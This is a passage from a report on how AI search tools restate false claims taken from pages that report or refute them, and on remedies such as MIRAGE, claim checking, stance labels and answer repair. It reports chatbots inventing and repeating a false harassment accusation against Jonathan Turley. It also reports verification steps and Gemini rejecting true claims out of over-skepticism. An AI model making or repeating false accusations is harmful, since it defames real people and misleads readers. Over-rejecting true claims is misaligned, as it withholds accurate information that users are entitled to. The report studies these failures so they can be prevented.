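After a single replacement, 23% of the questions had already collapsed. The model cited its own articles more often than their number would predict, even after Druck and Smith allowed for quality. Across all 1,528 simulations, which also used Gemini and Claude models, 79.6% ended in collapse. No collapse occurred when Druck and Smith added no AI-written articles.

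The loop can also change an answer that the model initially gave consistently. Asked for the best video games of all time, the model named Half-Life in all ten of its first answers, but the game later disappeared from its lists. By the end, the model's ten lists were identical. Their agreement reflected which of its earlier answers remained, so it was weak evidence of opinion outside the simulation.

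The simulation doesn't show how false claims spread. Druck and Smith excluded factual questions because ten correct answers to the same factual question should agree. They also added no new human-written pages, though on the real web such pages would probably slow the collapse. Both work for Graphite, the marketing firm whose estimates of AI writing appeared earlier.

They also found far more AI writing among ChatGPT's sources than Allaham and Diakopoulos did. Their detector classed 38.9% of the cited pages as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June, compared with 7.3% in the earlier audit. Most of their questions compared products, businesses or places, which attract a lot of marketing, and they counted pages that mixed human and AI writing. On their more general questions, the June figure was 27.5%.

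Alemohammad and colleagues repeated their citation test over several rounds with eight of the models, adding 120 model-written papers to the catalogue each time. The original papers' share of citations fell from 100% to 15.6%, mainly because the new papers outnumbered them. The originals made up 8.3% of the final catalogue, so the models still cited them more often than if they had chosen at random. AI text can therefore crowd out older sources even when models don't prefer it. The simulation showed papers at random, but a search engine might speed up this process by making popular papers easier to find.

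Metales and colleagues simulated a model learning from a stream of news reports that included false claims. Each false claim had one origin and ten copies, while each true claim had one to three independent origins. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports accepted every false claim but only 25% of the true ones. Counting pages can thus favour a false claim over a true one if more people copy the false one.

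None of these simulations included pages that report a claim in order to reject it, so they are better evidence about counting copies than about misreading denials. A restated error would also keep spreading only if someone published the second system's false answer as fact, and in the confirmed cases reporters presented those answers as mistakes.

### Do capable models already discount copies?

Some current models do this arithmetic almost perfectly. Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol 2,976 problems with three reports from each of two sources. Opus came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact probability on all but two, and Sol on all but one. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three exact copies as 2.9 independent reports.

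However, Shao and colleagues told the models in the prompts which reports shared a source, how reliable each report was and how strongly the reports depended on one another. In a follow-up with 998 of the problems, they described the dependence only in words. Opus then matched the exact answer on 319 problems and Sol on 435. Many of the wrong answers were unavoidable, because the exact answer relied on numbers the models no longer had. Opus still discounted related reports by roughly the right amount, treating three agreeing reports as worth 1.86 independent ones when the correct figure was 1.70.

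*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on invented disputes. In one comparison, two messengers passed on either the same original record or two separate ones. Using separate records changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points and those of the smaller Qwen3.5-27B by 59. Repeating one report changed Qwen's choices by only 2 points, so Qwen was responding to the origin of the reports, not just their number.

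Separate records changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points in that comparison but by less than one point in another part of the study, which also varied the sources' past reliability and the quality of their evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified which source had been more reliable, but swapping the sources' track records did not change its choices. A model can likewise identify that two reports share an origin without using that information in its answer.

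Some models also become too skeptical when they learn that reports are copies. Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that three identical reports were reprints of one news agency story. It then accepted none of the false claims, although it had accepted 64% of them after a single report without the note. It also rejected every true claim about the invented people. Three copies of one story should be as credible as a single report, so Gemini seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story itself. The note made no significant difference to the smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4.

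The objection is therefore right about the best models when somebody tells them where the reports came from. On the open web, a search tool usually has to work this out for itself. This is easier for corrections of AI errors than for most news, because corrections normally name the chatbot that made the claim. A capable model that receives five full corrections can see that they all concern one answer, but it can't tell that they share an origin if it receives only the five sentences about the closed bridge.

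## Remedies and how well they work

Bing repeated ChatGPT's accusation against Jonathan Turley and cited his denial as the source. A remedy for restated errors should be able to prevent that kind of answer. The studies behind the table used other examples, so its judgements are inferred from how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Would it have stopped Bing's answer about Turley? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
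| Excluding satire and forum posts | No | Loses some useful first-hand advice |
| Blocking an answer by hand | Yes, for that wording | Someone has to notice the error first |
| Using only credible websites | No | Loses accurate small sites |
| Grouping pages that share an origin | No, but it would have shown fewer apparent sources | May merge pages that are really independent |
| Searching for refutations | Possibly | More searches for every answer |
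| Checking each claim against reliable pages | Probably | Rejects true claims that have little coverage |
| Labelling each passage with its stance | Probably | A wrong label affects every later answer |
| Declining to answer | Yes | The reader gets no correction either |
| Deleting unsupported claims afterwards | Only if the checker noticed the denial | Deletes accurate claims too |
| Showing evidence for and against | Partly, because readers would have seen the denial | More to read |
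| Blocking excerpts of the quoted accusation | Only if every copy did the same | Can hide part of the correction |

### Changes by search companies

Google's *AI Overviews*, a company blog post from late May 2024, explained the errors that followed the product's general release and listed some of "more than a dozen technical improvements". One error was an answer to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly anyone had asked this before, and one of the few pages about it was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google began using less satire and improved its detection of nonsensical questions, for which it would show no AI Overview. It also limited forum posts and similar material in answers that could give misleading advice.

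These changes dealt with the Reddit joke behind the original advice to put glue on pizza. But they didn't stop the second glue answer, in June, because its source, Katie Notopoulos's article, was neither satire nor a forum post. The filter for nonsensical questions should have caught "how much glue to add to pizza" but evidently missed it. Turley's column would also have passed the source filters, since it was a serious article in a national newspaper.

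The post also acknowledged that AI Overviews had misinterpreted the language on a page in a small number of cases. Repeating an error from a page that reports it is this kind of mistake, but the only remedies Google named were better algorithms and removing answers that broke its policies. Google reported policy violations on fewer than one in seven million different queries. Those policies cover harmful or obscene content, so the figure doesn't measure how often answers are wrong.

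Google has since published more about how it chooses sources. It requires supporting pages to be more reliable when a question is about health or money. According to documentation from November 2026, quoted in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026), the model receives "snippets" of the top-ranked articles as the basis for an AI Overview. A snippet is a short excerpt, so a denial elsewhere in the article may never reach the model.

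Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* uses "corroboration" to mean linking to pages that support the answer. Journalists usually mean confirmation by a separate source, but one page would satisfy Google's definition. The page also covers what publishers can do if Google misattributes their content. Such advice could have helped Sean Endicott in 2023, when Bing made him look like the source of Bard's error.

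Other changes affect the links around an answer. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, May 2026) announced new ways of showing these links. Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search* describes a "Highly Cited" label for original reporting that other outlets often refer to. Turley's column might have earned the label because other sites retold it. The label would have helped readers find the column but would not have shown them that the column contradicted the answer.

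### Correcting one answer at a time

Google removes some individual answers, although it writes that it doesn't simply fix queries "one by one". In January 2026 The Guardian reported that AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A patient could therefore mistake an abnormal result for a healthy one. Google stopped showing AI Overviews for the two questions The Guardian had named, but TechSpot noted that slightly different wordings still produced them.

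TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) lists "lft reference range" (LFT is short for liver function test) among the wordings that still produced an AI Overview. A person would recognise it as the same question, but a block on an exact phrase doesn't cover it. Each new wording can also start its own searches and return different passages, so the system may repeat the error from other material. Several hours after The Guardian's report, TechCrunch found that none of the reworded questions produced an AI Overview either. Google may have extended the block, but the company doesn't comment on individual removals.

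Other answers The Guardian had criticised stayed online. According to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, Google's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that many were not inaccurate and were supported by high-quality websites. Critics objected that an accurate answer can still leave out the context a patient needs.

Blocking Eugene Volokh's prompt would have stopped the answer that The Washington Post received from Bing. A direct question about Turley might have needed another block, and every other search tool would have needed its own, since ChatGPT's change had no effect on Bing. Blocking by hand is useful after someone complains, but it can't prevent the first harmful answer. Companies may do more of it if they face legal liability. In June 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk,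 2026) reported one ruling that imposed such liability.

### Comparing the retrieved pages

A search tool can also check the pages it finds against one another before it writes an answer. In *MIRAGE*, Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a system that combines a credibility score, a count of agreeing sources and a search for refutations.

MIRAGE takes 20 retrieved passages and treats each sentence as a claim. A small language model then compares similar sentences from different passages and labels whether they support or contradict each other. For up to eight of the highest-ranked claims, MIRAGE also searches for evidence against them. It scores each claim mainly by how many others support it, with smaller bonuses for a credible website and a high search rank. It drops claims that conflict with the rest.

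The remaining claims must come from at least two websites, and at most 98% of the links between the claims may be contradictions. If the claims meet both conditions, the model writes its answer from them alone. Otherwise it ignores the search results and answers from what it learned in training, with an instruction to be open about uncertainty.

To test this, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite accurate passages so that each contained at least one factual error. Some changes reversed a statement, such as turning "was not convicted" into "was convicted". The table gives average factuality scores out of 100 for GPT-4o-mini's answers. The model scored 76 without any documents.

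| Passages supplied | Ordinary retrieval | With MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| All accurate | 85 | 88 |
| Half false | 54 | 83 |
| All false | 40 | 78 |

The gain with half the passages false is impressive. MIRAGE still used the search results for 49% of those questions, compared with 87% when all the passages were accurate. With only false passages, it rejected the search results every time, so its score of 78 comes from the model's memory and the more cautious instruction. Relying on the model's memory would be risky for an accusation like the one against Turley, because ChatGPT had invented it without any documents.

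The perfect rejection rate may also be partly due to the set-up. The 98% limit on contradictions is very lenient, allowing 49 contradictions for every supporting link, and removing it hurt the all-false results far less than removing the website count. MIRAGE identifies a website from its address, and the instructions for writing false passages ruled out web addresses in the text. If the false passages lost their original addresses, MIRAGE would have counted them all as one "unknown" website and rejected them for that reason alone.

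Restated errors pose a different problem. Each false passage in the experiment had its own errors, but copies of a correction all quote the same one. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that misinformation repeated across sources "may also appear trustworthy". Suppose two news sites carry the newspaper's article about the town bridge. Both copies would include the chatbot's sentence about the closure, so MIRAGE would count one as support for the other. The copies would also satisfy its rule about websites, because their addresses differ.

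MIRAGE might not compare the denial at all. To save time, it compares two sentences only if the longer one contains at least 62% of the different words in the shorter one. The council's denial has 11 different words, and the chatbot's sentence contains five of them ("the", "bridge", "is", "and" and "repairs"), or 45%. The headline "Chatbot wrongly says the town bridge is closed" would just qualify, with five of its eight words (62.5%), if it was still attached to the passage.

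The credibility score wouldn't help much either. MIRAGE gives Wikipedia 0.90, government and university sites 0.80, a few major news organisations 0.70, .org addresses 0.65, most .com addresses 0.50 and forums 0.20. Turley's blog has a .org address, so it would score higher than many newspapers. Better ratings wouldn't solve this, because the column Bing misrepresented was fully credible.

Grouping pages by origin would correct the count of supporting websites. A system could do this by matching near-identical text or by looking for the chatbot's name, which corrections normally include. Bing would then have presented Turley's column and its retellings as one source. But a model can give this information too much weight and reject true claims, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

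Searching for refutations looks more promising. When Eletter and colleagues removed this step, the score fell from 83 to 71 in tests where half the passages were false. In the bridge case, such a search might find the council's notice, which doesn't repeat the error. In Turley's case, it would mostly have found the same column and copies of it, so the system would still have had to recognise the denial.

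### Checking a claim against reliable pages

An experiment on requests for fake news provides some of the best evidence that retrieved documents can reduce false statements. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) collected false claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had investigated. They turned these into 440 requests for an article presenting the claim as true, each in eight languages. Without any check, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 68% of the requested English articles about the United States and at least 97% of the requested Nepali articles about each region.

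The researchers then added a check before the writing step. A model turned each request into a search query, and a search service returned five documents, excluding websites on a list of unreliable sources. A separate step compared the documents with the claim and labelled the claim factual or non-factual. If the documents contradicted the claim, the writing model never received the request. This reduced the misinformation Llama wrote by up to 53%, depending on the language.

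This success depended on the credibility list and the comparison step as well as on giving the model documents. The list removed many bad sources, and the comparison step only had to judge whether the documents supported the claim. An ordinary AI search tool has its model search the documents for an answer, so a sentence quoting a chatbot's error can look useful. A model that has to judge the claim is more likely to detect that the document's writer rejects it.

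The check also blocked accurate articles. Khan and colleagues tested it on 400 requests based on true claims. Llama had fulfilled almost all of them without the check, but fulfilled significantly fewer with it. The researchers attribute the drop to "over-skepticism", since the system tended to reject a claim when the five documents didn't clearly confirm it. Accuracy was highest for claims about the United States and stayed low for searches in Igbo, a language with few web pages. The researchers chose the number of documents by trying several values on the same data, which may make the results slightly too favourable.

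The check would probably have caught the accusation against Turley. Once published, his column was a reliable document contradicting the accusation. Before that, the search should have found no confirmation, which would also have counted against the accusation. But Volokh's prompt didn't mention Turley, so Bing would have had to check each claim in its draft answer rather than the question.

The same caution could reject a true accusation that only one small outlet had reported, much as Factually dismissed the shooting near Chicago.

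### Keeping the stance in the answer

A less drastic remedy is to label each passage with the page author's view of the claim. The system would read the whole page before cutting it into passages, then add a label such as "Claim made by: ChatGPT. Author's view: false." The writing model would receive this label even if the passage contained only the accusation.

Two experiments support this indirectly, Kwon's with labelled fields and Jiao and colleagues' with verdicts attached to GPT-4o's summaries, but neither used web pages that reject a chatbot's claim. A search company would have to pay for a model to read each page in full, though it could do this once, when indexing the page. The label also has to be able to name both the chatbot and the person correcting it.

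Another rule would be to keep the attribution in the answer unless the page's author also asserts the claim. Perplexity's reply about glue did this by explaining that the idea came from a joke. In Turley's case, however, the best answer would have left him out. Volokh had asked for examples of professors accused of harassment, and even "ChatGPT falsely accused Turley" would have linked his name to the subject. If someone asks whether the accusation was true, the answer should include both the attribution and the denial.

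Declining to answer, as ChatGPT did with Volokh's prompt, is the simplest way to avoid restating an error. But a refusal doesn't correct the false claim for a reader who has already seen it. Declining works best when a system can tell that its evidence is missing or contradictory, and some systems are poor at this.

### Repairing a finished answer

Other methods check an answer after the model has written it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three ways of repairing unsupported claims, using RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked every passage that the source documents didn't support.

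A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers, which the researchers split into 7,926 short claims. A second model compared each claim with the source and sent 3,014 for repair. The first repair method deleted these claims. The second, extraction, tried to replace each claim with the source sentence or phrase that shared the most words with it. The third had a model rewrite the claim, and used extraction if the rewrite failed a further check. The second and third methods deleted the claim if no replacement passed.

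For example, one answer said that a woman had been arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both claims, while extraction and rewriting kept the prison term and dropped the date.

Three language models then judged whether each full answer still contained anything unsupported. The first column of figures gives the share of claims each method kept.

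| Method | Claims kept | Still faulty (Qwen) | Still faulty (Llama) | Still faulty (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| Deletion | 62% | 54% | 65% | 95% |
| Extraction | 72% | 62% | 69% | 96% |
| Rewriting | 79% | 65% | 71% | 98% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, but they disagreed so much about individual answers that the size of the improvement is uncertain. The human annotators had found errors in only 81% of the unrepaired answers. Deletion also has a built-in advantage because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were more useful to readers.

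The checker flagged far too many claims. It caught 86% of the claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, but 60% of the claims it flagged had no marked error. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the 176 accurate answers that reached the repair stage because the detector had flagged them by mistake. The system left another 1,581 accurate answers unchanged, so it edited about 8% of all accurate answers.

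For a restated error, the result depends on whether the checker detects the denial. The checker received the full source, so it could have detected that Turley rejected the accusation, but it could also have found ChatGPT's words in the column and accepted the claim. Extraction adds a risk because the sentence that shares the most words with the accusation is ChatGPT's own. If the system extracted that sentence, it would depend on the final check to reject the same accusation again. Rewriting the claim to add "ChatGPT falsely claimed" could be the best repair, but the researchers didn't test attribution.

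This method also can't detect a false source, since it compares the answer only with the documents already retrieved. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) address this by checking each claim against the original article, Wikipedia and the open web. Models from two companies judge the evidence, and a third company's model makes small edits where the first two find a contradiction. Xie and Ni report more accurate news summaries and compare the method to a journalist's search for independent sources. But a claim that appears on both Wikipedia and a news site can come from a single origin, as happened with the "Brazilian aardvark".

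### Showing the evidence on both sides

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) presents a method that sorts retrieved passages into one set that supports a claim and another that refutes it. In one example, the claim is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by a certain date. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627, so the method puts the first in the supporting set and the second in the refuting set.

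A language model first estimates how likely each passage is to support or refute the claim. The method then uses 2,000 claims with known evidence to set one cut-off for supporting passages and another for refuting ones. With a 90% target, it keeps at least one correct supporting passage for 90% of the claims that have one, and does the same for refuting passages. The guarantee holds for new claims only if they resemble those 2,000 and the search has found relevant evidence.

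The method met its target on similar claims, with rates of 92.1% for support and 92.9% for refutation. To do so, it needed a supporting set of about three passages, fewer than half of which actually supported the claim. The rates fell to 83.3% and 81.5% on a different collection, for which the researchers set new cut-offs. The method's verdicts on that collection were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% for a version that looked only for support and could never return "refuted".

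The method performed poorly in a small trial with live search. A model answered 60 questions using passages from a search, and the researchers split the answers into 194 claims. The search had found no supporting passage for 176 of them, yet the method marked 54.5% of those as supported. For 142 claims there was no evidence on either side, and the method still gave a verdict on all of them.

The low cut-off probably explains much of this. To reach the 90% target, the method admitted any passage with at least an 8% estimated chance of supporting the claim, so irrelevant passages got in easily. Also, most of the 194 claims were comments by the model about missing information. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how often the method would fail on ordinary answers.

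Jenkins and Cardei recommend keeping the supporting and refuting sets separate from the verdict, and the Turley case shows why. The passage quoting ChatGPT would probably have been classed as supporting and Turley's denial as refuting. A reader who saw both could have worked out what had happened. But the verdict goes to the side with the strongest passage, and a passage that repeats the accusation word for word could easily outscore a denial that is worded differently. The method scores each passage separately, so it can't use a denial in one passage to interpret a quotation in another.

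### What publishers can do

Publishers can make their corrections harder to misquote. A headline such as "Town bridge is open, despite chatbot's claim" is safer than the newspaper's original, because its first four words are true on their own. In the body of the article, "The chatbot falsely told drivers that the bridge was closed" is much safer than quoting the chatbot and denying its claim in the next paragraph, because a system might receive only one sentence.

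Fact-check markup is a machine-readable label that gives the claim, the person or system that made it and the publisher's verdict. If AI search tools read the markup and pass it to the writing model, it could supply the stance label described above, so no model would have to infer it. Full Fact's before-and-after results show that published corrections can improve AI answers, but they don't separate the effect of markup from that of a clearly written article. Publishing matched corrections with and without markup, and with each kind of headline, would show which of these measures matter.

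Some evidence suggests that a publisher can change an AI answer about its own business. Semrush's *How Feature Upvote fixed Google's wrong AI Overview answer* reports that a software company took days to get Google's AI Overview to acknowledge that its product had an API. Semrush sells tools for this kind of work, and one success doesn't show how often such efforts fail. A company is also clearly an authority on its own product's features, whereas readers and search systems have more reason to doubt a person who denies an accusation.

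Publishers can also use tags that tell a search engine not to show excerpts from a page. Applying such a tag to the whole page would keep the quoted error out of answers from tools that obey it, but would also remove the correction, and Full Fact's results show what could be lost. In a data void, the tool might then rely on a careless copy or on what it learned in training.

Google also accepts a tag that covers only part of a page. A newspaper could put it around the chatbot's quoted words and leave the headline and the denial available, which should harm the newspaper much less than blocking the whole page. To protect Turley, USA Today and every site that retold his column would have had to use the tag, since Bing could have taken the accusation from any copy without it.
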